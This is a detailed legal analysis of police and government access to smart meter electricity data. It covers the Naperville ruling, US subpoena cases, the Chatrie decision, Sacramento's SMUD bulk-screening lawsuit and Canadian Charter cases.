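Franklin thinks the Seventh Circuit used the lack of a criminal purpose to dismiss the residents' privacy interests without properly examining them. Her argument draws partly on *Camara*, where the Supreme Court said that a search without a criminal purpose is less hostile but still examined the occupant's privacy interests at length. The Court thought it would be "surely anomalous" to protect people's homes fully only when they are suspected of crimes. San Francisco had also pointed to safeguards in its inspection rules, but the Court still ruled against its programme.

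She also criticizes the court for ignoring the location of the search when it weighed the two sides' interests. This is slightly unfair, because the judges did compare meter readings with an ordinary search of a home. But they gave the home little weight at this stage, and treated the intrusion as minor because no one physically entered. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Kyllo*, where the agents never entered the house either.

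Franklin's best point is that years of readings show the occupants' habits, while a conventional search shows what is in a home on one day. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker on a car, five Supreme Court justices expressed concern about long-term monitoring even of a person's public movements. The Seventh Circuit recognised this problem when it decided whether there had been a search, and warned about police analysing many homes over many years. A few pages later, it called the same collection "minimally invasive", which is difficult to reconcile with its earlier description. Limiting access to utility employees reduces the risk of misuse, but doesn't make the data less revealing.

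Franklin is also sceptical of Naperville's bill of rights. A city can break its own privacy rules without violating the Fourth Amendment, because the Supreme Court treats additional local protections as a matter of local law. Pressure to disclose the data could be considerable. In 2017, the Californian utility PG&E received 343 legal demands for customer records, covering about 125,800 people. Inferences from such records can also be wrong. In 2011, detectives used utility records to identify a man they thought was running a major cannabis operation, but he was running a home business with high-wattage computer servers.

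Franklin goes too far when she says that Naperville's residents would have no constitutional recourse if the city began sharing their data with police. The court expressly said that easier police access might change its conclusion, so residents could at least bring a new case. She also cites experiments in which researchers used smart meter data to identify the film someone was watching. These experiments have little bearing on Naperville because the method relies on changes in a television's power use from scene to scene, which 15-minute totals would not show.

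Franklin proposes that government bodies should need a warrant or the customer's consent to collect detailed readings from an identifiable home. She argues that the burden would be small because publicly owned utilities serve only about 15% of American customers, and those utilities could combine or anonymise readings or have an outside company store them. A clear rule would spare judges from deciding whether an interval of 15, ten or five minutes between readings is too short. But having an outside company store the readings could weaken residents' protection, because it would introduce the third party that was missing in *Naperville*.

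### Are smart meters still "not yet so pervasive"?

The Seventh Circuit cited no figures when it found that smart meters were "not yet so pervasive" as to be in general public use under *Kyllo*. *Nearly half of all U.S. electricity customers have smart meters*, an article by the federal government's energy statistics agency (EIA), reported that 47% of customers already had them at the end of 2016. They have since become much more common.

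| End of year | Smart meters in the US (millions) | Share of all meters |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 78.9 | 51.9% |
| 2018 | 86.8 | 56.4% |
| 2020 | 103.1 | 64.6% |
| 2022 | 119.3 | 72.3% |
| 2023 | 128.4 | 76.8% |

More than half of American meters were already smart when the court ruled. By the end of 2023, the share was 77.3% for homes, 73.3% for commercial customers and 74.5% for industrial ones. These figures come from the *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering*, an annual report by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. They count meters that record consumption at least hourly and send it to the utility at least daily, so some may not take 15-minute readings.

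The share is probably higher now. NRECA's *Electric Cooperatives Continue to Lead Industry AMI Deployment* (2026), an analysis of federal data by the electric cooperatives' trade association, puts it at 87% for cooperatives and 83% for the rest of the industry in 2024. That would be a rise of more than six percentage points in a year, compared with 4.5 the year before, so the association may have counted slightly differently from FERC.

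The phrase "not yet so pervasive" is plainly out of date as a description of smart meters. Kerr anticipated this in 2018 and thought it would have an odd effect. Governments would have to be careful while they introduced smart meters, but would face no constitutional limits on using them once they were everywhere. A city could then end its residents' protection by making them all accept the meters.

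However, the court's test also required routine use by the general public. Most households now have a smart meter, but it is utilities that use them to monitor homes. An ordinary person can buy a thermal camera and point it at the house next door, but can't read the neighbours' interval data. On this view, smart meters could reach every home in the country without meeting the requirement. This seems the better reading, because the court also described smart meters as the equipment of a "highly specialized industry", and that is still true. But the court's words "not yet" give a city some basis for arguing the opposite.

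Adoption also varies a lot by region. FERC reports that smart meters made up 90.1% of all meters in Texas and its neighbouring states at the end of 2023, but only 25.4% in New England. In the region that includes Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, the share was 81.3%. Some customers can also refuse a smart meter, which Naperville's residents could not do. A Colorado law signed in May 2025 requires the utilities it covers to tell residential customers about their right to refuse a smart meter before installing one.

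## Police access to utility records: from monthly bills to Chatrie

Naperville's residents objected to their utility recording the data. In most criminal cases, nobody disputes that a utility may measure its customers' electricity use, and the dispute is over police access to the records. Courts have to consider collection and police access separately, so the Seventh Circuit's ruling that Naperville could collect the readings did not mean that police could obtain them.

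### Records by subpoena

In January 2009, a Nebraska state investigator working on a missing-person case smelled raw marijuana near the garage of David McIntyre's house in Crofton. He had noticed the same smell a month earlier at McIntyre's other home, and McIntyre had two old drug arrests. The investigator phoned the local utility, the Cedar-Knox Public Power District, whose manager told him to get a subpoena. The county attorney issued one, and the manager handed over a single sheet showing three years of electricity use.

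Police cited this sheet when they applied for a warrant to scan the house with a thermal imager. The scan suggested the garage was using more electricity than the living areas. They used a second warrant to scan neighbouring homes, where the living areas gave off more heat than the garages. They then searched the house under a third warrant and found the plants. Police needed a judge's approval for the thermal scans because of *Kyllo*, but they needed only a prosecutor's signature to get three years of consumption records.

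McIntyre argued that the records deserved the same protection as the heat readings in *Kyllo* because they revealed much the same about his home. In *United States v. McIntyre*, Judge Smith (2011) of the Eighth Circuit accepted that the information might be similar, but held that how police obtained it was "legally significant". The agents in *Kyllo* had pointed an unusual device at a home, whereas these officers had served a subpoena on a utility. He cited the Supreme Court's cases on bank records and dialled numbers, and reasoned that McIntyre had "voluntarily conveyed" the information to the power district by using electricity. He took most of this reasoning from a 2006 trial court decision in Oregon.

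The analysis is rather thin. Smith did not consider whether anyone can realistically choose not to use electricity. He also called the power district a third party without discussing its status as a public body.

The sheet also mistakenly showed a huge spike in November 2008 because the utility had combined that month's figures with December's. McIntyre asked for a hearing on whether this had misled the judge who issued the warrants. Smith upheld the denial because nothing suggested that the officers knew about the error or had obvious reasons to doubt the figures.

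A year later, the Ninth Circuit considered an appeal by the Golden Valley Electric Association, a member-owned cooperative that served about 44,000 meters in and around Fairbanks, Alaska. In late 2010, as part of a criminal investigation, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) demanded the cooperative's records for three homes, including customers' names, payment card details and more than 14 months of electricity use. It used an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without first going to a judge or grand jury. The cooperative refused, citing its policy of keeping members' records confidential. It complied when a trial court ordered it to, but appealed.

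In *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association*, Judge Fletcher (2012) ruled for the government. He explained that an agency must have authority from Congress, follow the required procedure, and ask for records relevant to its investigation, but it does not need probable cause. Relevance is a low standard, and even records that might clear a suspect can meet it.

The cooperative objected that electricity use often fluctuates in Alaska, so a change in consumption proves little. Fletcher answered that the main consideration is how a home's use compares with that of others nearby. He cited a suspected growing operation in California, where the household spent $251 to $687 a month on electricity while the neighbourhood average was $78 to $95.

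Fletcher did not question the value of these comparisons or the government's right to make them. He wrote that even if the cooperative could assert its customers' privacy rights, the records belonged to the cooperative and were no more personal than the bank records in *Miller*.

The ruling leaves utilities some room to resist. An agency cannot enforce this kind of subpoena itself, so it must ask a court for an order if a utility refuses. Fletcher also thought a company's guarantee of confidentiality might sometimes justify a refusal, but Golden Valley had shown only an internal policy, not an agreement with its customers. He stressed that the DEA had named three addresses. The Ninth Circuit had previously blocked an immigration subpoena for records about unnamed people at a labour camp where 150 families lived, because the statute did not authorise such a demand. *Golden Valley* is therefore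 weak support for bulk screening, where investigators have no particular customer in mind.

### A split court in Washington State

States can protect utility records more strongly than the Fourth Amendment does. The best-known attempt to find such protection in a state constitution, in Washington, fell one vote short.

In June 1991, Warner Childress, the treasurer of a publicly owned utility in Clallam County, phoned a drug task force to report high electricity use in a garage. Officers had asked employees at staff meetings to report suspicious activity, and Childress had already contacted the task force on his own initiative at least six times. Police then requested the records, got a warrant and found marijuana, and a court convicted Mark and Pamela Maxfield.

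In *Matter of Maxfield*, Justice Johnson (1997) concluded that the call had violated the state constitution, which forbids disturbing people in their "private affairs" without "authority of law". He reasoned that electricity is even more of a necessity than a telephone, and that customers reveal how much they use only to get the service. He considered their privacy interest "minimal", so a statute could allow disclosure without a warrant if it required some suspicion of a crime. Childress had little basis for suspicion because the electricity connection was new, with no earlier consumption to compare, and according to an inspection report, the garage would contain pottery kilns.

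Johnson wrote this as the court's holding, but only three of the other eight justices joined him. Justice Madsen cast the fifth vote to throw out the convictions, but she relied on a statute. The statute required police to state in writing that they suspected a particular person of a crime and reasonably believed the records would help show whether the suspicion was correct. She agreed with the four dissenters that the constitution did not protect the records, and noted that courts in Alaska, Colorado and Idaho had reached the same conclusion under their own constitutions.

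In *Levine v. City of Bothell*, a federal judge later counted the votes the same way, holding that a majority of the justices in *Maxfield* had rejected a constitutional right to privacy in electricity records (Pechman, 2012). *Maxfield* is therefore better evidence that a legislature can protect these records than that a constitution already does.

Washington's statute wasn't very demanding in practice. In *Levine*, police sent a public utility a request that misspelled the customer's name and mentioned a "possible grow up". An employee faxed back a picture of the electricity data the next day. Pechman considered the request sufficient. She also held that customers could not sue a utility under the statute, because the statute regulated only the police. The account was in the name of a machining business, but her constitutional ruling did not depend on this.

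Justice Guy's dissent in *Maxfield* reflects the older cases' assumption that a meter record shows only total consumption. He argued that high consumption at an address reveals no specific activity, unlike a list of telephone calls or the contents of a rubbish bin. That was reasonable for such records, but it is much less convincing when the record can show what time a household gets up and which weeks it spends away.

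### From seven days of phone records to two hours

The Supreme Court has not ruled on police access to meter data, but it has twice refused to apply the third-party doctrine to phone location records.

In *Carpenter*, police investigating a series of robberies at Radio Shack stores ordered phone companies, without a warrant, to hand over records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records were fairly crude, placing the phone within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles an average of 101 times a day. In 2018, the Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It was particularly concerned that companies keep such records on everyone, which lets police reconstruct the past movements of a person they had no reason to follow at the time. It did not decide whether police could get records for a shorter period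 without a warrant.

The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. In May 2019, a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and security cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone as he approached. Police got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to identify phones that were within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History service recorded users' positions about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 people. It then provided two hours of movements for nine of them, including places outside the 150-metre radius. Finally, it named three people, including Okello Chatrie.

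The Court held by six votes to three that police had conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. Justice Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but rejected her reasoning. Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court.

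The government argued that two hours of data was too little, which Kagan dismissed as a request for a "grace period". She replied that one short trip, such as a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer, can be very private. In *Katz*, police had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. Kagan also doubted that courts could set a workable limit. If the limit were six hours, for example, police might ask for one six-hour period and then another starting half an hour later.

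Kagan's most important argument for meter data concerns databases. Officers who follow a suspect for two hours learn about those two hours, while officers who can search a record of everyone's past movements can choose which two hours to examine. Kagan thought this choice was a practical benefit to the government, not a limit on its power. A utility's archive gives police a similar choice on a smaller scale, because they can wait until they have a suspect and then ask about a particular night.

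The government conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that an officer cannot know in advance what surveillance will reveal, so whether the surveillance is a search cannot depend on what it reveals.

### Data that people have not really shared

The government also invoked the third-party doctrine because Chatrie had allowed Google to collect his location. Kagan drew on *Carpenter* to ask how revealing the data is and whether the person has shared it in the ordinary sense of the word.

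Location History was more revealing than the records in *Carpenter* because it was more precise and took about 720 readings a day. It could estimate which floor of a building someone was on.

The harder question was whether Chatrie had shared his location data. Phones connect to cell towers automatically, but people had to turn on Location History, and the government estimated that only a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, sometimes warning that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, and did not tell them in those prompts how often or how precisely it would record their location. She added that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires agreeing to something, so a court that treated each agreement as voluntary exposure would leave little protected. She also declined to make the answer depend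 on how many people use a service, because courts would then have to decide what percentage is enough.

Kagan added that people use Location History as a personal journal, which they can consult and edit. This strengthened Chatrie's case, but protection can't depend on it, because the Court protected cell tower records in *Carpenter* even though most people never look at them.

The Court didn't overrule *Miller* or *Smith v. Maryland*, and its holding covers only cell-phone location information. Commentators disagree about how far its reasoning will extend. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes the decision as narrow and incremental, but notes that the Court never fully explained why bank records and location records deserve different treatment. In Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US*, law professor Matthew Tokson sees a "sea change" in how the Court decides whether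 someone has disclosed data voluntarily, and he thinks the third-party doctrine is "on life support".

Lower courts cannot yet disregard the doctrine, though Tokson may well be right about where the law is heading. Before *Chatrie*, some were still applying it vigorously to digital records. Fallon, a lawyer writing about the decision, cites *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on applying the doctrine to digital information, but lists searches of large databases among the questions the decision leaves open.

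### Gorsuch's property argument and Alito's missing boundary

Gorsuch would abandon both the expectation-of-privacy test and the third-party doctrine. He would start with the Fourth Amendment's text, which protects people's "papers" and "effects", and ask whether the data belongs to the person. He thought Chatrie's did. Chatrie's agreement with Google called the data "your" information, and he could edit, export or delete it. Virginia law also describes computer data as a form of property. Gorsuch compared Google to a valet, who parks a customer's car but doesn't own it.

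This argument would probably help electricity customers less than Kagan's. A customer may be able to download meter readings, but normally can't edit them or make the utility delete them. In *Golden Valley*, the court also held that the utility owned its records. A state could strengthen customers' position by passing a law that makes them the owners of their interval data. Without such a law, a judge who follows Gorsuch might well decide that the readings belong to the utility.

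Alito disputed that even Chatrie owned the relevant information. Google had given police a spreadsheet of facts about Chatrie's movements, and Alito thought nobody owns historical facts. By that reasoning, a customer would not own the fact that their house used two kilowatt-hours between 6 and 7 p.m.

Alito's main objection was that *Chatrie* leaves no clear boundary. In *Carpenter*, the Court had called its decision narrow and emphasised that it involved a long, detailed record that people could not avoid creating. After *Chatrie*, police need a warrant for phone location data however short the period and however easily the person could have refused to share it. Alito asked why police should still be able to get bank records without one. Payment cards are also hard to live without, and a list of purchases can reveal a person's religion, politics and medical treatment. He raised the same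 question about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and warned that the warrant requirement "might soon come for all forms of digital surveillance".

Alito has a point about bank records. Kagan's two questions give judges a starting point, but she did not explain how revealing data must be to deserve protection, or whether a very revealing record deserves it when someone freely chose to create it. Accepting *Carpenter* doesn't settle these matters either. In her short dissent, Barrett had "no quarrel" with that decision but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

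### Applying the two questions to a meter

*Chatrie* was not about electricity, so any application to meter data is an inference from the Court's reasoning. Whether the reasoning applies probably depends on how detailed the meter records are.

A monthly bill reveals little about what anyone did on a particular day, and customers expect the utility to know their monthly total because it needs the figure to charge them. Customers have little choice about creating this record, which favours protection, but a lack of choice doesn't seem to be enough when the data is not especially revealing. People can hardly avoid having a bank account either, and *Miller* still allows police to obtain bank records without a warrant.

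Police can probably still subpoena monthly totals, and *McIntyre* and *Golden Valley* are likely to remain good law for such records. As Fletcher noted on a different issue, a three-judge panel in the Ninth Circuit must follow the circuit's precedents unless a later Supreme Court decision is "clearly irreconcilable" with them. A defence lawyer could argue that a monthly total is now just an extract from a much more detailed database, like the two hours of data in *Chatrie*. That argument is probably wrong, because two hours of location data show exactly where someone was during those hours, whereas adding up 2,880 readings conceals when the household used its electricity.

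The case for protecting 15-minute readings is much stronger. A smart meter set to this interval produces almost as many data points a day as the phone records in *Carpenter*:

| Record | Data points per day |
|---|---|
| 15-minute meter readings | 96 |
| Cell-tower records in *Carpenter* (average) | 101 |
| Google Location History | 720 |
| One-second meter readings | 86,400 |

These numbers don't prove that the records are equally revealing. A phone's location records can show visits to a doctor, a church or a hotel, while a meter records the electricity used in one building and doesn't identify who is using it. Electricity use doesn't even prove that someone is home, because a timer can turn on the lights in an empty house. A government lawyer could reasonably argue that 15-minute readings are closer to the "limited types of personal information" in the older cases than to a record of someone's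 whole life.

A home's meter always measures what is happening inside the home, where the Court has protected privacy most strongly. Kagan relied on *Karo*, the beeper case, because even a beeper could reveal whether a person was in a house at a particular time. Fifteen-minute meter readings can often suggest this too, and a utility may have years of them on file.

Customers also share these readings only in a weak sense, since they sign up for electricity and the meter then sends the data automatically. Even where they can refuse a smart meter, *Chatrie* makes it harder to say that everyone who keeps one volunteered the data, especially if the utility never explained what the readings could reveal. The Seventh Circuit had already doubted in *Naperville* that buying electricity amounts to a voluntary disclosure. Police should probably need a warrant for a home's 15-minute readings, but a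 court could still decide otherwise without contradicting any Supreme Court holding.

One-second readings are easier to classify as revealing because they can show when a kettle is boiling. It would be hard to argue seriously that they describe nothing specific. If a utility collected them from every home as a condition of service, the answers to both of Kagan's questions would strongly favour protection.

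But utilities generally use longer intervals, so police might get one-second data from a company that sells home energy monitors. The customer would have chosen to buy the device, perhaps because it identifies appliances. Alito would presumably say the customer shared the data voluntarily. Kagan rejected a similar argument about Location History, but much of her reasoning was about how people use smartphones, which most people can't easily do without. Few people would say that of an energy monitor. One-second data could therefore raise the hardest question about voluntary sharing, even though it reveals the most.

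If a court protects interval data, police would normally need a warrant rather than a subpoena like the DEA's, because *Carpenter* rejected the argument that an order to produce documents can never be a search. Under *Chatrie*, asking for only one evening's readings would not avoid that requirement. Police could still act without a warrant in an emergency.

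## Sacramento: screening every customer for high electricity use

Police in Sacramento, California, asked the local utility to search its customers' records for possible suspects, whereas investigators in *McIntyre* and *Golden Valley* wanted the records of particular addresses. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned utility with about 650,000 customers, did these searches for roughly a decade. It gave police more than 33,000 tips about households with high electricity use, according to EFF, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs. In November 2025, a judge held that this bulk screening broke a state privacy statute but rejected a constitutional claim against it.

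### How the screening worked

The programme began in about 2014, when a police captain arranged for SMUD to supply lists of heavy users periodically. Police were looking for houses converted into cannabis farms, which the city associated with electrical fires, robberies and toxic mould. In 2016, California voters legalised growing up to six plants at home. The following year, Sacramento introduced penalties of $500 for each plant above six. EFF's *First Amended Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint* alleges that the city imposed nearly $100 million in penalties in two years, including some on landlords when police had no evidence that they were involved in their tenants' growing.

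The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) describes the process police used from July 2023. About every three months, a civilian police employee sent SMUD a separate request for each zip code. Each request covered all residential customers who had used at least 2,800 kilowatt-hours in the previous month. Police had changed this threshold several times, most recently in 2022, because growers were escaping detection with more efficient equipment.

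SMUD replied with names, addresses and monthly totals. The police employee deleted addresses outside the city and sent the list back. SMUD's analysts then checked the remaining customers' interval data for a daily cycle of 12 or 18 hours of high use. They looked for these cycles because growers commonly light young cannabis plants for 18 hours a day and mature ones for 12. Police received the names of customers who fitted the pattern, but not the interval data.

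The petition alleged that SMUD's meters took readings every 15 minutes or less, but SMUD told the court that its analysts worked with hourly readings, and EFF has since used the hourly figure too. Hourly readings are enough to detect a large bank of lamps that switches on and off once a day.

Customers on the final list who had used less than 8,000 kilowatt-hours usually got a letter. It warned them that someone might be growing cannabis illegally at the property and gave them 30 days to correct any violation. If they didn't respond, police typically asked SMUD for newer data. If a customer had used more than 8,000 kilowatt-hours or had dealt with police before, officers generally skipped the letter and investigated the address, for example by inspecting the house from outside. They applied for a search warrant if they found probable cause.

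SMUD's analysts processed these forms and also looked for electricity theft. According to the petition, an officer texted one analyst to complain that a colleague was struggling to get his first cannabis warrant, and asked for a "target you could recommend". The analyst searched the customer data and found "nothing big", but still sent three addresses.

### Many causes, one reading

Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor who lives with his elderly mother, was one of the people who sued. In *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate*, he swore that nobody in his household had ever grown cannabis. A spinal cord injury prevents his body from regulating its temperature properly, so he runs heat pumps or air conditioning almost constantly. He also charges an electric wheelchair at home.

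In May 2020, two sheriff's deputies came to Nguyen's gate and demanded to search the house. One said SMUD had reported high electricity use and accused him of growing marijuana. When Nguyen refused to let them in without a warrant, the deputy called him a liar, put a hand over his holstered gun and threatened to come back and arrest him. SMUD first denied disclosing Nguyen's data, then admitted it a few days later.

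Deputies had also come a few years earlier, when one pushed Nguyen aside and they searched the house without a warrant, finding nothing. The petitioners say only that they believe SMUD's data led to this search too. The county sheriff's office, which was not a party to the case, made both visits, so they don't show how well the city's own procedure worked.

In another example from the petition, a woman told police that her elderly mother, whose name was on a list, kept her lights on all the time because she felt unsafe. Some customers ran computers around the clock to mine cryptocurrency. The petitioners also pointed to large houses, electric heating, heated swimming pools, Christmas lights and vegetables growing in a tent. One SMUD analyst sent police a list and warned that it might include "some high users in there that aren't growing too".

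A monthly total can't distinguish between these causes. Heating equipment that draws 3.9 kilowatts day and night uses 2,808 kilowatt-hours in 30 days. So do lamps that draw 5.2 kilowatts for 18 hours a day, and lamps that draw 7.8 kilowatts for 12. All three households would be just over Sacramento's threshold, and only the hourly readings would distinguish them.

According to the city's figures, about 4,800 customers within the city exceeded the threshold in October 2023, and SMUD found that four of them fitted the lighting pattern. The next three lists of matching customers had nine, six and nine names. If the pattern was a good test for cannabis farms, more than 99.9% of the customers above the threshold in October 2023 were not running one. SMUD had given the police department the names and addresses of everyone above the threshold, although the city said that only the civilian employee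 saw that longer list.

The pattern test also has weaknesses. A grower with two rooms could avoid detection by lighting them alternately, which would keep the load almost flat. Someone who grows vegetables, or six legal cannabis plants, may use lamps on the same schedule as an illegal grower. The city acknowledged that some customers who fitted the pattern were not growing cannabis, and said it therefore generally sent a letter or investigated further before seeking a warrant.

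In its defence, the city said that police seized illegal cannabis in 97% of the 575 searches under warrants that originated from SMUD data between 2018 and 2023. It also said it knew of no other way to find these houses before a fire or robbery drew attention to them. The 97% figure measures the accuracy of the whole investigation, including the officers' own enquiries and a judge's review. It excludes everyone who got a warning letter or a visit but never faced a warrant. Police found no illegal growing in the remaining 3% of searches, or about 17.

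### The evidence on Asian residents

According to the petition, 86% of the city's penalties in the two years before September 2019 fell on owners with recognisably Asian names. It also alleged that a police officer deleted the non-Asian names from one of SMUD's lists before passing it on, and that a SMUD analyst left out homes in a mostly white neighbourhood. Another analyst allegedly texted police about two customers and pointed out that they were Asian. The city had its warning letter translated only into Chinese.

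SMUD responded in its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* that thousands of pages of documents had yielded only a few isolated communications. It disputed the authenticity of the text message, which was undated and which the analyst did not remember sending. SMUD said that the police, not SMUD, had shortened the list, and that it saw no evidence that they had chosen names by ethnicity. The petitioners had cited a 2017 email exchange, but SMUD said that its analyst was merely corroborating the original tip, which had described the suspects as Asian.

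That last explanation isn't very reassuring, because the analyst wrote that one interesting thing about an address was "the multiple Asians that have reported there through Experian", a credit-reporting company. A resident's ethnicity does not make high electricity use more suspicious.

The 86% figure counts penalties, which come at the end of the process, so it can't show whether SMUD's searches, the officers' choices or something else caused the imbalance. SMUD noted that even the petitioners' expert accepted that meter data doesn't reveal race. But the lists included names, and a long list of ambiguous readings gives officers a lot of freedom to choose whom to pursue. The lawsuit did not include a separate discrimination claim, so the judge did not have to decide whether anyone had discriminated.

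### What counts as an "ongoing investigation"

Section 8381 of California's Public Utilities Code, which dates from 2010, prohibits a publicly owned electric utility from sharing a customer's consumption data without consent. One exception covers disclosures that state or federal law requires. SMUD and the city relied on the state's public records law, which requires a public utility to release a customer's name, address and usage at the request of police "relative to an ongoing investigation". An earlier version of that provision would have let police get the data just by asking, but legislators added the investigation requirement before passing it.

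Customers of California's private utilities had stronger protection. According to the petition, the state regulator's rules let those companies give customer data to police only with a search warrant or a subpoena approved by a judge.

No court had interpreted the phrase "ongoing investigation" in this law. The City of Sacramento argued that its continuing effort to enforce a cannabis ordinance qualified, since identifying suspects is part of investigating. It also noted that the law lists court orders and police requests separately. If police needed probable cause to make a request, they could get a warrant instead, and the provision for requests would be pointless. This is a good argument against requiring probable cause, but it doesn't show that police can proceed with no evidence, because a neighbour's complaint can start an investigation long before there are grounds for a warrant.

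SMUD argued that it had no choice because, under the law, utilities "shall" release the data. It did not think a utility should decide what counts as an investigation, and the police had certified on each form that there was one.

In *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD*, Judge Shelleyanne Chang rejected these arguments on 20 November 2025. She held that regular requests for whole zip codes, "without any report or other evidence" suggesting a crime, were not an ongoing investigation. The city had denied that the programme was dragnet surveillance, but at the hearing Chang called it "a dragnet for all the users within a particular zip code".

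EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) quotes her finding that SMUD had created the form, with the reference to an investigation already printed on it. SMUD also knew that the requests reflected only the city's general interest in enforcing marijuana laws. This largely defeats SMUD's argument about certification, because the police were signing a statement that SMUD had written.

SMUD's other defences failed too. It claimed that it owned the data, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave it a right to share the data with other public bodies, and that customers consented through a privacy policy linked from their bills. It added that anyone worried about privacy could switch to a traditional meter for about $145 plus $14 a month. Only about 700 customers had one, compared with some 750,000 smart meters in use.

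Chang did not specify how much evidence police need before they can ask for data. A report about one house would probably be enough under her reasoning, even if it fell well short of probable cause.

### What the court granted and denied

The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) put the order into effect on 8 January. A writ of mandate is a court order that requires a public body to carry out its legal duties.

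| Claim | Against SMUD and its chief executive | Against the city and its police chief |
|---|---|---|
| Section 8381 | Granted | Denied |
| Search clause of the California Constitution | Denied | Denied |

Only Nguyen and Khurshid Khoja, a SMUD customer and lawyer for legal cannabis businesses, won the order against SMUD. The Asian American Liberation Network, the community group the case is named after, failed to show it was entitled to sue. The city had argued that section 8381 restricts the utility that discloses data and places no duty on the police who request it.

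The constitutional claim rested on the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, not on the Fourth Amendment. The city relied on *People v. Stanley* (1999), in which a California appeals court found no reasonable expectation of privacy in the quantity of electricity delivered to a home, reasoning that a total doesn't show what the electricity is for. The city also cited the false leads, arguing that data which couldn't distinguish a cannabis farm from a swimming pool revealed nothing private.

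SMUD added that hourly readings were too coarse to raise privacy concerns. It accused the petitioners' expert, Stephen Wicker, of changing his opinion to suit his clients. A draft of his report had limited the privacy risk to readings taken at intervals of half an hour or less, and the final version extended it to hourly readings. By SMUD's account, he conceded that hourly data could at most confirm whether someone was home, though even that reveals something about the inside of a house.

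EFF thinks Chang misunderstood the constitutional problem, because SMUD searched detailed readings on behalf of the police and told them what it found. This objection is strong because *Stanley* concerned total electricity use, and nobody can find a 12-hour cycle in a monthly total. SMUD had to examine hourly readings to produce the final list, so the police benefited from the readings without holding them. But all nine justices in *Kyllo* agreed that an inference is not in itself a search, and SMUD already held the readings for its own purposes. The petitioners would have a better argument today, because Chang ruled seven months before the Supreme Court protected phone location records in *Chatrie*.

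Both SMUD and the city tried to distinguish *Naperville*. Naperville won partly because its utility had promised to require a warrant or court order before giving police customer data, but SMUD told the court that Naperville had reported its meter readings to the police. SMUD had required neither a warrant nor a court order, so *Naperville* supports its programme less than SMUD claimed.

### After the judgment

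The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) orders SMUD to stop giving police customer information by zip code under the investigation exception unless there is an ongoing investigation. SMUD had 60 days to report how it had complied. Police can still ask for a particular customer's data without a warrant if they are investigating that person. The writ doesn't mention the law's other exceptions, such as the one for data an agency needs for its official duties, although EFF reports that Chang did not accept SMUD's attempts to rely on them.

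SMUD said it would "happily comply" and was grateful to be relieved of "labor-intensive" requests. EFF mentioned no appeal in its March 2026 motion to recover about $2.1 million in legal fees. The ruling probably changed little in practice that year, because the city had sent its last request in November 2024. SMUD attributed the halt to the decriminalisation of marijuana.

EFF said that public utilities throughout California should now understand that they can't hand over customers' data without evidence of a particular crime. Utilities have good reason to heed the ruling, but a trial court's decision does not bind other courts. Section 8381 protects "a customer's" consumption data, but the city had asked only for residential customers' data, so Chang did not need to decide whether police could screen shops, factories or data centres in the same way.

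## Canada: Gomboc and the Surrey electrical inspections

Canadian police and city inspectors have also used electricity records to look for cannabis farms. Canadian courts judge this practice under section 8 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which gives everyone "the right to be secure against unreasonable search or seizure". As in the United States, courts first ask whether officials intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Section 8 applies only if they did, and courts then presume that a search without a warrant was unreasonable.

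Canada has no third-party doctrine. The Supreme Court of Canada's majority in *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), a case about IP addresses, noted that the Court had rejected the American rule as early as 1988. A customer's privacy claim therefore doesn't fail just because a utility holds the records, and Canadian judges have argued mostly about how much the records reveal.

### Plant and the "biographical core"

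In *R. v. Plant (R.S.)* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada found little privacy in computerised records of a home's total electricity use. It held that section 8 protects a "biographical core of personal information" that people in a free and democratic society would want to keep from the state. This core includes information that "tends to reveal intimate details of the lifestyle and personal choices of the individual", but the electricity records fell outside it. In *R. v. Tessling* (2004), the Court took a similar view of heat escaping from a house, unlike the US Supreme Court in *Kyllo*.

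A court could read "tends to reveal" as referring to what one record revealed about one house, or to what records of that kind generally allow officials to infer. Most of the later disagreement about electricity data is over which reading to apply.

### Five days of readings from one house

One winter, a Calgary police officer dealing with an unrelated incident noticed that Daniel Gomboc's roof was the only one in the area without snow. The windows were heavy with condensation and moisture had stained the curtains. According to *Is R v Gomboc really only about a homeowner’s expectation of privacy* (Seaman, 2011), drug officers then smelled growing marijuana, watched the house and questioned the neighbours. Without applying for a warrant, they also asked Enmax, the local electricity company, to attach a digital recording ammeter to the power line, and Enmax agreed.

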